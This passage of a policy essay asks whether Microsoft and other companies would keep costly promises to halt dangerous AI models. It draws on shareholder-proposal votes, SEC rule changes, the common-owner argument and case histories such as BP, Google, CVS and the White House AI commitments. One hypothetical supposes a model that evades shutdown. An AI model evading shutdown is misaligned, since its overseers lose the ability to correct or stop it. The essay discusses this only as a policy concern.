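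In the earlier example, directors who counted only shareholders' money and faced no penalty for breaking the pledge would stop only if the chance of ruin was at least 10%. That threshold falls to about 0.3% with the middle estimate of G and to 1.3% in the high case.

At a 2% chance of ruin, these directors would stop in all three cases even without a pledge. But most accidents would not ruin a company that earns $133.7 billion a year. If the worst accident would cost Microsoft $100 billion, a 2% chance of it gives an expected loss, E, of only $2 billion, which is less than G even in the low case. In the middle case, the penalty for breaking the pledge, L, would have to be more than $7.5 billion to make the company stop.

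Directors may also look at the share price instead of a table like this one. A 5% fall would take $184 billion off Microsoft's value, almost twenty times the middle estimate. Investors might be right that the halt would do that much damage, for example if they expected it to become permanent. But some of the fall would come from what the announcement revealed. A company that cancels a model because it evades shutdown also tells investors that the technology is harder to control than they had believed. That is bad news about every AI product the company hoped to sell, and it would be true whether or not the company stopped. A board that counted the whole fall as a cost of stopping would therefore overestimate G.

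The estimate depends mainly on what Microsoft stops. If it withdrew every AI product for a year, including other developers' models, and lost all $80 billion of revenue, the same method would give a cost of about $127 billion after tax. The risk of ruin needed to justify stopping would rise to 3.4%, so at a 2% risk the directors would not stop. The promise Microsoft has made apparently does not cover an unmodified OpenAI model. Microsoft can probably afford to keep that promise, largely because it would continue to sell other developers' models, but one of those might be just as hard to control.

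## Can shareholders push a company towards more safety?

Shareholders who want a company to take fewer risks with AI can put a resolution to a vote at its annual meeting. None of the AI resolutions at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta won a majority between 2024 and November 2026, and nearly all were requests for a report. Investors who hold shares across the whole market have a good financial reason to ask for more, but the largest of them seldom do.

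### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, lets a shareholder file a proposal after holding $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The company must then print the proposal in its proxy statement and send it to every other shareholder, so filing costs the shareholder very little.

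The company can exclude a proposal on certain grounds, such as a missed deadline or a subject that is part of ordinary business. A proposal on a major social question can escape the ordinary-business exclusion unless it micromanages the company. Microsoft could therefore easily exclude a resolution to cancel a particular model, but a resolution for a report on AI risks would be harder to exclude.

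Companies traditionally asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action letter" before excluding a shareholder proposal. The letter gives the staff's view but does not bind anyone (Ballotpedia, 2026). Microsoft's *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) describes two exclusions. The staff agreed that Microsoft could omit one proposal because its filer had not met the ownership requirement. Microsoft also asked to omit a proposal it considered late. When a government shutdown stopped the staff from replying, the company withdrew that request and excluded the proposal anyway.

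Most proposals are advisory because state law gives the board, not the shareholders, the power to manage the company. Filers therefore word them as requests, and the board may refuse even if the proposal passes.

### What a vote can achieve

Microsoft's shareholders occasionally outvote its board. In 2021 a proposal for an assessment of the company's sexual harassment policies won 77.97% of the vote, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Touts $39.8B in Returns During Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2021). GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business* notes that the proposal led to a published report. Directors who ignore a majority vote also risk losing their seats, because proxy advisers, which sell voting recommendations to institutions, often recommend voting against them.

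The effect of a 20% or 25% vote is harder to establish. In December 2023, a request for a report on AI misinformation won 21.20% at Microsoft, according to PRI's *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation*, an entry in an investor network's database. In May 2024, Microsoft published its first report on how it develops and deploys AI responsibly, but it had promised that report in July 2023, before the vote. Open MIC, which organises shareholder campaigns at technology companies, found the report inadequate and helped refile the proposal. Support then fell to 18.67%.

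A shareholder proposal that wins about 10% of the vote may be hard to bring back. A company can exclude a repeated proposal for a time if it won less than 5% on its first vote, less than 15% on its second, or less than 25% on a third or later vote. A proposal about Microsoft's AI tools for oil and gas won 9.71% in 2024 and 8.75% in 2025, and it is not on the 2026 ballot.

Shareholders sometimes get more by withdrawing a proposal than by taking it to a vote, so a count of successful votes leaves out some of what they achieve. In 2022 a religious congregation dropped a proposal about whether Microsoft's lobbying matched its principles on AI and human rights after the company promised better disclosure, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022).

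### The AI votes so far

The table lists the main votes on AI and closely related uses of cloud computing. Microsoft's percentages come from its published results, including its *Form 8-K* (2024).

| Company and meeting | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on improper use of outside data to train AI | 36.19% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on data centres in countries with human rights problems | 32.03% |
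| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 18.67% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | 9.71% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on data centres in countries with human rights problems | 27.48% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on human rights due diligence | 26.34% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on improper use of outside data to train AI | 13.36% |
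| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | 8.75% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on censorship by generative AI | 0.69% |
| Microsoft, December 2026 | Report on human rights due diligence | Pending |
| Amazon, May 2024 | New board committee on AI | About 10% |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Report on improper use of outside data to train AI | 10.79% |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Stronger board oversight of AI's human rights risks | Failed |
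| Amazon, May 2026 | Reports on data centres and climate commitments | Failed |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | About 18% |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | 13 proposals, some on AI | All failed |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Ten proposals on all subjects | All failed |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | About 17% |

Amazon has the clearest record of shareholders rejecting outside proposals. They voted down all 14 in 2024 and all eight in 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon investors again reject all shareholder proposals* (2025). The 10.79% vote on data usage oversight comes from PRI's *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC*, and GeekWire reported that the human rights proposal failed. Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth* (2026) reports that none passed in 2026 either. Alphabet's shareholders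 rejected all 13 proposals at its 2025 meeting, according to TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board*.

The overall percentages at Alphabet and Meta understate support among outside investors because the founders hold so many votes. Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's votes, so 17% overall means that more than 40% of the other votes supported the misinformation report. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, a proposal to give every share one vote won 31%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis, estimates that it would have won about 96% without the founders' class of shares. A proposal at either company can therefore show what outside investors want, but it cannot pass if the founders oppose it.

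Microsoft has no such founder, and its largest fall in support is hard to explain. PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* and PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation* show that the 2024 and 2025 requests about training data were almost identical. Yet votes in favour fell from 1.80 billion shares to 0.68 billion, a difference of about 15% of the company's shares, so some of its largest holders almost certainly changed their minds. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis had recommended voting for the 2024 version, arguing that shareholders would benefit from more disclosure. Investors could also withdraw their support for a safety request within a year.

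The human rights proposal asks Microsoft to assess how well it checks whether customers, including armies, misuse its AI and cloud services. Microsoft had withdrawn some services from an Israeli military unit before the 2025 vote. The 60 investors who filed the proposal that year together owned only $80 million of stock, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, but it won the votes of about 18% of all Microsoft's shares. Norway's government pension fund and a major proxy adviser backed it. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, called it politically motivated and welcomed its defeat. Shareholders were due to vote on the proposal again on 8 December 2026, and the result was still pending in early December.

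None of the specific requests in the table asked a company to set a rule for stopping a model or to report on loss of control. The closest may be PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, whose title covers development as well as release, but a board can oversee AI without committing to halt anything. The votes therefore measure investors' interest in misinformation, training data and customers' conduct, and nobody knows how many investors would support a rule for stopping a model.

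### The SEC wants to give up its rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, the shareholder proposal rule. Its staff had already withdrawn from disputes over which proposals companies could exclude. They stopped answering most no-action requests in November 2025 and announced in August 2026 that they would answer none, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026).

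Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, argued in July that the first step had done little damage. Companies had excluded proposals at about the usual rate, and shareholders had filed only six lawsuits over exclusions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. But suing costs far more than filing a proposal, so many excluded shareholders may have given up.

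The SEC's main argument for abolition is that it now believes it exceeded the powers Congress gave it by making the rule, which also intrudes on state law (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). Without the rule, state law and each company's own documents would determine what shareholders may propose. Washington law would apply to Microsoft, and Delaware law to the other three companies. Atkins has suggested that advisory proposals may not be a proper subject for a vote in Delaware. SHARE, a Canadian organisation that advises investors, objected that his earlier plan for testing this idea would sideline investors.

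A second change would make it easier for a company to vote the proxies it collects from shareholders against a proposal that a shareholder raises at the meeting but the company leaves off its ballot. The company would have to explain how it meant to vote and offer a box for shareholders to check if they did not want to give it that power. Most small investors would probably leave it blank.

As You Sow (2026), a group that files many environmental and social shareholder proposals, condemned the SEC's plan to end Rule 14a-8, which dates from 1942. The public had 60 days to comment after the plan was officially published, and the SEC's *Submit Comments on S7-2026-32* (2026) was still online in mid-November. The SEC does not appear to have adopted a final rule by early December, so Rule 14a-8 remains in force.

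Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Microsoft to preserve shareholders' access to the ballot. Microsoft agreed to keep the existing eligibility thresholds for one year, which covers its 2027 meeting, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). The agreement protects small shareholders' right to file proposals, but it apparently does not widen the range of subjects Microsoft must accept, and it ends before most AI risks are likely to be settled. Chesser's group filed similar proposals at Procter & Gamble and Oracle, according to Mr. CorpGov's *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

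Shareholders could still vote against directors. Before Amazon's 2026 meeting, investors campaigned against three long-serving directors because the company had left proposals off its ballot. They blamed the board's nominating committee, according to PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* (2026). But every nominee won a majority. The board also has to guess which of many complaints led shareholders to vote against a director.

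### Why the owner of everything might want safety

A disaster at one company would also hurt a diversified owner, such as an index fund, through its shares in other companies. The legal scholar Madison Condon made this argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). She calculated that a very large fund manager could gain overall by making oil companies cut their emissions, even if its oil shares lost value.

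The same reasoning applies to a dangerous AI system. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company. One of them, an AI developer, can add $60 billion to its value by releasing a model. The other companies together are worth $49,000 billion, and the model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that destroys a tenth of that value. The expected damage to them is 2% of $4,900 billion, or $98 billion.

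| Expected effect of release, in $ billion | Investor with 5% of the developer only | Fund with 5% of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the developer's shares | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Loss on all other shares | 0 | 4.9 |
| Net result | A gain of 3.0 | A loss of 1.9 |

The fund should oppose the release if the chance of disaster is above about 1.2%. An investor who owns only the developer should support it however likely disaster is, as long as the $60 billion is already net of the developer's own losses.

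Stopping is also cheaper for the fund than for the developer. If Microsoft stops and its customers move to Google or Amazon, the fund keeps much of the profit because it owns those companies too. In the example, if rivals picked up $40 billion of the $60 billion, stopping would cost the fund $1 billion instead of $3 billion. But if the rivals release an equally dangerous model, the fund still faces the risk of disaster. So it would want all of them to stop together, and it is one of the few shareholders with votes at every listed developer.

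When applied to AI, the argument has a weakness that it mostly lacks for climate change. A powerful AI model could make other companies much more productive, and the fund would share in that gain. If release raised the value of all the other companies by 1%, they would gain $490 billion and the fund's share would be $24.5 billion, five times its expected loss. A diversified owner would then want the model released, perhaps sooner than the developer did. Diversification makes an investor count effects on other companies, but whether that favours caution depends on how likely and how large a disaster would be. At a 12% chance of disaster, for example, the fund would again oppose release.

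### Must directors consider the other shares?

James McRitchie, a veteran shareholder activist, tried to make this argument the basis of a legal duty. He owned Meta stock as part of a diversified portfolio, and in 2022 he sued Zuckerberg and the company's other directors. He alleged that Meta pursued its own profit in ways that harmed society and the wider economy, so that diversified shareholders lost more on their other investments than they gained on Meta. He also argued that the directors had a conflict of interest because much of their wealth was in Meta stock, so they would gain from profits that cost diversified shareholders money.

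In April 2024, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. He had to assume at that stage that the facts McRitchie alleged were true, so the question was whom directors serve. Laster held that they serve stockholders as owners of that corporation, not as owners of other companies, and that McRitchie was asking him to change the law. The directors' large holdings of Meta stock also created no conflict, because the directors had no duty to protect stockholders' wider portfolios and the holdings gave them a reason to raise Meta's value.

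A practical argument for the ruling is that shareholders own different portfolios, and a board cannot know them all. An employee whose savings are all in Meta would want different decisions from the board than a pension fund would. A board told to maximise every shareholder's total wealth could justify almost any decision, including one that helped a competitor, and a court would struggle to hold it accountable.

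A pension fund may vote its Meta or Microsoft shares in whatever way helps its whole portfolio. The *McRitchie* ruling limits directors' duties but does not restrict how shareholders vote. Diversified owners who want safety therefore have to ask for it, because a board, at least in Delaware, can lawfully ignore their other investments.

Most proposals have not made the portfolio argument very clearly. The requests about training data mentioned risks to the company and to "public welfare". According to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, supporters of the due diligence proposal warned of lawsuits, boycotts and damage to Microsoft's reputation. A fund manager can more easily defend a vote based on risks to Microsoft, but those risks leave out most of the harm that would follow from losing control of an AI system.

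### Why large funds seldom ask

An index fund's manager keeps very little of what good stewardship earns for investors. In the example, opposing the release is worth $1.9 billion to the fund's investors, but a manager that charges 0.05% a year would receive less than $1 million a year of that. Competitors' funds would gain equally without doing any work. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, two law professors, argue more generally in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that index fund managers have strong reasons to spend too little on stewardship and to defer to companies' executives.

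The objection is stronger against an expensive campaign than against a vote. A large manager has to decide how to vote its Microsoft shares anyway, and voting for a report costs it almost nothing extra. It could also spread the cost of hiring a few AI specialists over all the developers it holds shares in.

Politics has made even low-cost votes riskier for fund managers. In 2024 Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. The managers denied it, but a federal judge let most of the case proceed in 2025. A fund that told Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to all stop training models at the same time would invite a similar accusation. Asking each company to publish its own safety threshold would be easier to defend, because it would not require the companies to limit production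 together.

The SEC warned in 2025 that a large investor who pressured a company by threatening to vote against its management might have to make fuller disclosures, and BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies. That December, an executive order on proxy advisers also asked the SEC to consider curbing environmental and social proposals, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*.

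Support had been falling before these events. In the year to June 2024, Vanguard backed none of about 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies, and BlackRock backed about 4%. Both said that many proposals were too prescriptive or asked for things companies already did. That may be partly true, since nearly every group with a cause can file one, but a manager who wanted to avoid trouble in Texas would also have a reason to say it. Some managers now let clients choose how to vote their part of a fund, which could help savers who care about AI risk if they use the option.

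Norway's state-owned fund holds a small part of most large listed companies and, unlike commercial managers, has no fees to win from clients. In 2023 its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, published its views on responsible AI. It wants boards to take responsibility for AI, companies to be open about how they use it, and developers and users to manage its risks, and it supports comprehensive regulation. Legal & General, a large British manager, has published similar expectations about oversight, risk management and disclosure. Both sets of expectations concern how a company manages AI, and a company could meet them without naming any result that would make it stop.

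An investor could file a proposal asking Microsoft's board to report which test results would lead it to use its pause clause, who would make the decision and how long a halt would take. The board would keep its power to decide, so the proposal would be harder to dismiss as interference in daily business than an order to cancel a model. Under Microsoft's one-year agreement, someone who has owned $2,000 of its stock for three years could file the proposal for the 2027 meeting.

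## What happened when earlier corporate promises became expensive?

Companies have tended to keep public promises that cost them little and weaken those that became expensive. The evidence comes from a handful of famous cases and two studies of larger groups of companies. Neither study examined a promise to give up a valuable product.

### How a bidder defeats a promise that shareholders like

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) use a hypothetical company to explain amoral drift, the shedding of social commitments under market pressure. The company can operate "clean", earning $100 without polluting, or "dirty", earning $150 but causing $60 of damage to other people. Clean is better overall by $10, since the dirty option yields only $90 after subtracting the damage.

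Shareholders in the model care about such damage, but only when they feel responsible for it. Let λ be the weight that a shareholder puts on a dollar of damage to others, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as a dollar of profit). In a vote, she chooses clean if

**100 > 150 − 60λ**

which means that λ must be more than 5/6. A shareholder with a λ of 0.9 subtracts $54 from the dirty profit, gets $96 and votes for clean.

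The profits above can be treated as the value of one share. A bidder who cares only about money now offers $120 per share. He announces that if he wins control, he will force any holdouts to sell at $110 a share. (Both prices are invented, but they follow the pattern in the model.) He will buy every share offered to him, even if he ends up without a majority.

| | The bid fails | The bid succeeds |
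|---|---|---|
| She sells | She gets $120 and can buy the share back for $100 | She gets $120 |
| She refuses | Her share is worth $100 | She gets $110 |

She does better by selling in both columns. Her conscience hardly affects the result, because she owns so few shares that her sale is very unlikely to decide who wins. If the chance is one in a million, she counts the $54 of damage as about a two-hundredth of a cent. The other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder gets the company even if most of them would have voted against him. He then makes the company dirty and gains $30 a share.

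A board that expects this can keep control by making the company dirty first. The shares then rise to $150, and no bidder can profit by offering more.

The pressure works in only one direction. A philanthropist who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 a share for stock that would be worth $100 a share after the cleanup. She might well vote for the cleanup if asked, but few people will spend that much to make such a vote possible.

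The assumption about responsibility is questionable because some people refuse to own tobacco shares even though their refusal changes nothing. Hart and Zingales cite experiments in which people avoided moral choices. In one, half the subjects preferred not to face a decision about sharing money. In another, between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door when they knew a fundraiser was coming. These results fit the model, but selling shares is very different from avoiding a fundraiser.

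Hart and Zingales also concede that the kind of takeover they describe is now rare in the United States. Delaware's courts have made it very hard to offer one price to willing sellers and a much lower one to everyone else. Poison pills in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote first. A shareholder's vote matters only if it is decisive, so she has a reason to follow her conscience. An activist investor also needs other shareholders' votes, so it should not be able to overturn a promise that most of them support.

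Hart and Zingales think that some of the drift towards profit persists because boards mistakenly believe they have a legal duty to maximise it. Martin Shkreli, who ran the drug company Turing, raised the price of the medicine Daraprim fifty-fold and claimed that Delaware law obliged him to. Hart and Zingales reply that he could safely have refused to raise the price on the ground that the increase would ruin the company's reputation, as it did.

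### BP and its oil

The oil company BP made a costly promise in August 2020. Its chief executive, Bernard Looney, wrote in a note to staff, "We expect production to be around 40% lower by the end of the decade." That meant a drop from about 2.6 million barrels of oil and gas a day in 2019 to roughly 1.5 million in 2030. BP planned to increase its low-carbon spending tenfold while still spending around $9 billion a year on oil and gas. It cut its dividend the same day.

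Oil prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which increased the profit BP would lose by pumping less. In February 2023 the company changed its target to a 25% cut in production, according to S&P Global's *BP to spend up to $16 bil more by 2030* (2023). BP had just announced a record annual profit of $27.65 billion, as Fortune (2023) reported. But its shares had stayed roughly flat since Looney took over, while Shell's had gained 17% and Exxon's nearly 80%, according to the Irish Examiner's *BP posts record profit but infuriates climate activists*.

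The activist fund Elliott then built a stake of about 5%. In February 2025 BP gave up the production cut altogether and set a 2030 target of 2.3 million to 2.5 million barrels a day, about what it was already pumping. Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025) reports that BP also cut planned renewable energy spending by more than $5 billion a year and dropped a target for reducing emissions from customers' use of its products. BP stated the purpose openly in its announcement, *Growing Shareholder Value*.

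Elliott could not have outvoted the holders of the other 95% of BP's shares. BP did not ask shareholders to vote on the production target, so nobody knows whether most of them wanted to drop it. BP's shares fell 1.37% on the day of the reversal, to below where they were before the news of Elliott's stake, although BP had also announced smaller share buybacks.

Murray Auchincloss, who had replaced Looney, gave another reason. He told Reuters that the move to renewable energy had gone more slowly than BP expected and that demand for oil and gas was stronger. His point is partly fair, because if people want as much oil as before, other producers will replace some of what one company cuts. Hart and Zingales raise the same problem for a clean company whose only rival is dirty. The clean company may lose its whole market, and the damage happens anyway. They leave open whether it is acceptable to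 do harm that someone else would otherwise do. An AI developer with a rival close behind would face the same question and would probably be just as tempted to answer yes.

Meg O'Neill, BP's chief executive since April 2026, has kept the company focused on oil and gas after what The Irish Times' *BP CEO says company must sharpen financial discipline* (2026) calls an unsuccessful push into renewables. She has put the American biogas business up for sale, according to Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026). The newsletter Energy Musings reports in *BP plc* (2026) that BP plans to reduce the stated value of its clean-energy businesses by $3 billion to $4.5 billion, and that O'Neill will present her strategy on 15 December.

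### Etsy, Danone and Google

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, went public in 2015 as a certified B Corp, a status the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. To keep the certification, Etsy had to become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit.

By early 2017 Etsy's shares were well below their first-day price. A hedge fund with about 2% of the company demanded lower costs, and private equity investors bought a larger stake. In May the board replaced the chief executive. Etsy laid off more than a fifth of its staff over the next two months, and in November it announced that it would let its B Corp certification lapse. The shares rose more than tenfold over the following four years. Some of that gain came from online shopping during the pandemic, and nobody can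 say how much of it required giving up the certification.

Danone, the French food company, had much clearer support from its shareholders. In June 2020 more than 99% of the votes favoured making it an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status for companies that write social goals into their articles of association. The chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, told shareholders they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that business should pursue profit.

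Danone's shares lost about a quarter of their value that year, while its main rivals did better. Two funds with small stakes campaigned against Faber, and the board removed him in March 2021, nine months after the vote. Danone kept its legal status, and the funds said they objected to its poor results and to how much power Faber held, so this is a weaker example of a broken promise than people often claim. It still suggests that shareholders who vote for a social mission may not accept lower returns for long.

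No activist investor could have forced Alphabet to act in the same way, because its founders hold so many of the votes. In 2018 some 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of uses for which it would not build AI, including weapons and surveillance that breaks international norms.

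Google removed that list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead in developing it. Under the new principles, Google commits to human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out any particular use.

Maven was reportedly worth $15 million to Google at first, which was nothing to a company of its size. By 2022 Google was one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The penalty from staff had probably fallen as well. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests over a cloud contract with Israel, and the company carried on as before. In the terms of the credibility condition, G (the profit forgone) had grown and L (the penalty for breaking the promise) had shrunk. Founders'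 control protected the promise from other shareholders for nearly seven years, but it couldn't protect it from the company's own leaders once they changed their minds. (Competition also played a part when Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in 2026.)

### Cigarettes and police cameras

In February 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS announced that it would stop selling tobacco by October. It stopped a month early and has apparently never resumed. The company expected to lose about $2 billion in annual sales, or 1.6% of its revenue, and about 17 cents of profit per share, or roughly 4%.

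CVS also had commercial reasons. It was trying to win business from insurers and employers as a health-care company, and selling cigarettes was hard to reconcile with running clinics in the same stores. It changed its name to CVS Health the day it stopped selling them. CVS was willing to act alone, since Walgreens, its closest competitor, kept selling tobacco. Anyone can check whether CVS has kept its promise by visiting a store.

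In June 2020, during the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd, three technology companies limited the use of facial recognition within a few days of each other.

| Company | What it promised in June 2020 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering general-purpose facial recognition | In 2023 it won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometrics system that includes face matching. It said that this did not involve mass surveillance |
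| Amazon | To bar police from using its face-matching software for one year | It extended the ban indefinitely in 2021. In 2024 the Justice Department disclosed an FBI project with the same software, and Amazon denied that this broke the ban, since the software has other functions |
| Microsoft | To sell no facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governs it | It wrote the ban into its customer terms, and in 2024 applied it to OpenAI's models on its cloud. Congress has passed no such law |

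None of the three companies appears to have withdrawn its policy by late 2026. But IBM and Amazon each had to explain why a new contract fell outside the wording of its promise. Outsiders have little evidence beyond the companies' own accounts.

These promises cost the companies very little money. One sheriff's office in Oregon that used Amazon's software heavily was reportedly paying about $7 a month for it. IBM had only a small share of the market, and Microsoft had hardly entered the business it pledged to stay out of. Microsoft's ban has lasted more than six years, through a change of president and much friendlier relations between technology companies and the police.

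### What Microsoft and Meta did when a case came up

Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after months of protests by its own staff, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that Israel's military was using the company's services to harm people in Gaza. In August, *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a second review, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September cut the unit off from some storage and AI services.

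Microsoft took this enforcement action against a government customer without a court order. But the action was narrow, since the company kept its other business with Israel's military, and the lost revenue must have been trivial for a company of its size. The first review had missed the problem, partly because Microsoft does not look at what customers store, and it was found by reporters with sources inside the unit. If a Microsoft model failed an internal safety test, the public would similarly learn of it only if reporters had a source inside the company.

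Meta is the closest example of a company actually stopping. In September 2026 Zuckerberg said the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026. Zuckerberg was arguing at the time that the industry did not need to slow down together, and an example of a company holding back on its own supported his argument. A delay also costs much less than a cancellation. Still, he could have released the model without being outvoted, and he says he chose to wait. That is some evidence that a founder with control will accept a short delay, though only he and his staff know how much money was at stake.

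### Studies that followed whole groups of companies

Individual cases become famous because something dramatic happened, so they may not be typical. Two research teams avoided this problem by checking what every signatory of a particular promise did afterwards.

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. The 181 chief executives who signed it committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Many commentators saw this as a historic change, but Zingales dismissed it as "a marketing ploy with no real bite" (quoted in Fortune, 2021).

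For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) collected more than 600 documents from the 128 listed American companies whose chief executives had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. They reasoned that a company that meant to change its purpose would change the documents that state it, and they looked for such changes over the two years after the statement.

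Almost 100 of the companies updated their governance guidelines in that time. Hardly any changed what the guidelines said about the company's purpose, and most of the updated versions repeated an explicit commitment to put shareholders first. Only one company's bylaws mentioned groups other than shareholders in any relevant way. Shareholders filed more than forty proposals asking 26 of the companies to carry out the statement. All 26 opposed them, and most replied that signing had not required them to change anything. The companies generally paid directors partly in stock, and none tied directors' pay to how employees or customers fared.

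The last two findings are the strongest evidence. A company might leave its bylaws alone out of habit, but when shareholders asked what the promise required, a large majority of companies answered in official filings that it required nothing new. The companies could reply that they already treated people well, and the Business Roundtable says that its members kept their commitments, but documents can't settle whether they did. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) also examined the signatories, in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, and found no evidence that they had behaved as the statement described. Bebchuk and Tallarita had criticised the statement before they began their study, but they put their documents online, so anyone who doubts their reading can check it.

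The second promise is a set of eight voluntary commitments on AI that the White House persuaded fifteen companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, to make in 2023. These included testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting what they can do. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each company, two researchers independently looked for published evidence up to the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

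The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was about 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

Wang and colleagues counted only what each company had published about itself, and most of the commitments did not require publication, so a score of 53.3% does not mean that companies broke nearly half their promises. A company might guard its model weights well and sensibly not disclose how. Some scores were also too high, because many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio without developing models that produce them. The safest conclusion is that, more than a year after most of these companies signed, outsiders could confirm only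 about half of what they had promised.

The White House commitments also cost companies little. None required a company to give up a product, and several described things a careful developer would do anyway. A high score on them is useful evidence that a company can run tests and write reports, but it is little evidence of whether the company would cancel a model worth billions of dollars.

### Why some promises lasted

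The promises that lasted affected only a small part of each company's revenue. CVS gave up 1.6% of its sales, and police facial recognition was worth almost nothing to the companies that gave it up. BP's promise, which did not last, was to shrink its main business by 40%.

The rule was usually clear as well. "No tobacco" leaves little to dispute, but the Business Roundtable's statement was so broad that companies could claim to have kept it by doing nothing. IBM's promise about "general-purpose" facial recognition falls between the two, and it led to a dispute.

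It also helps somewhat if outsiders can see a breach. BP publishes its production every quarter, so it could not have missed its target secretly, and it announced a new target instead. Google and Etsy also withdrew their promises openly. Visibility stops a company from secretly breaking a promise, but a company that is free to rewrite the promise doesn't need to, and the penalty for rewriting seems to have been small in these cases. Microsoft can likewise rewrite its frontier safety framework.

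Timing may matter as much as any of this. CVS stopped selling tobacco within seven months of its announcement, and the facial recognition bans took effect at once, so the companies had already borne much of the cost and reorganised around it before anyone might have reconsidered. BP's promise required a new sacrifice every year for ten years, whoever was in charge. The timing is even worse for an AI company's pledge to stop, because the whole cost comes later.

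On cost alone, Microsoft's promise looks more like CVS's than BP's. By the middle estimate, a one-year halt to its own frontier models would cost about 7% of one year's profit, while CVS gave up roughly 4% of its profit every year. A halt that lasted for years, or that also covered OpenAI's models, would make the promise look more like BP's. Microsoft's pause clause also lacks the other advantages of a tobacco ban, because the company decides for itself when a risk is too great, and customers cannot see the test results as they could see whether a store still sold cigarettes.

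These cases are weak statistical evidence because there are fewer than ten of them and people remember them for how they turned out. Companies seldom make the news for quietly keeping an expensive promise for twenty years or quietly dropping a cheap one. It is also easy to assume, once a promise has been broken, that it must have been expensive. Google's weapons pledge, for example, was cheap and fairly clear in 2018, so anyone applying these rules then would have expected it to last. The explanation that its cost was going to rise relies partly on hindsight.

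A better test would list every dated promise that a few hundred companies made in a given year, estimate the cost of each before anyone knew the outcome, and follow them all for a decade. The Business Roundtable and White House studies came closest, because they included every company that fitted their definition. But neither of the promises they studied required a company to abandon a profitable product, so we still don't know how often listed companies keep promises that do.

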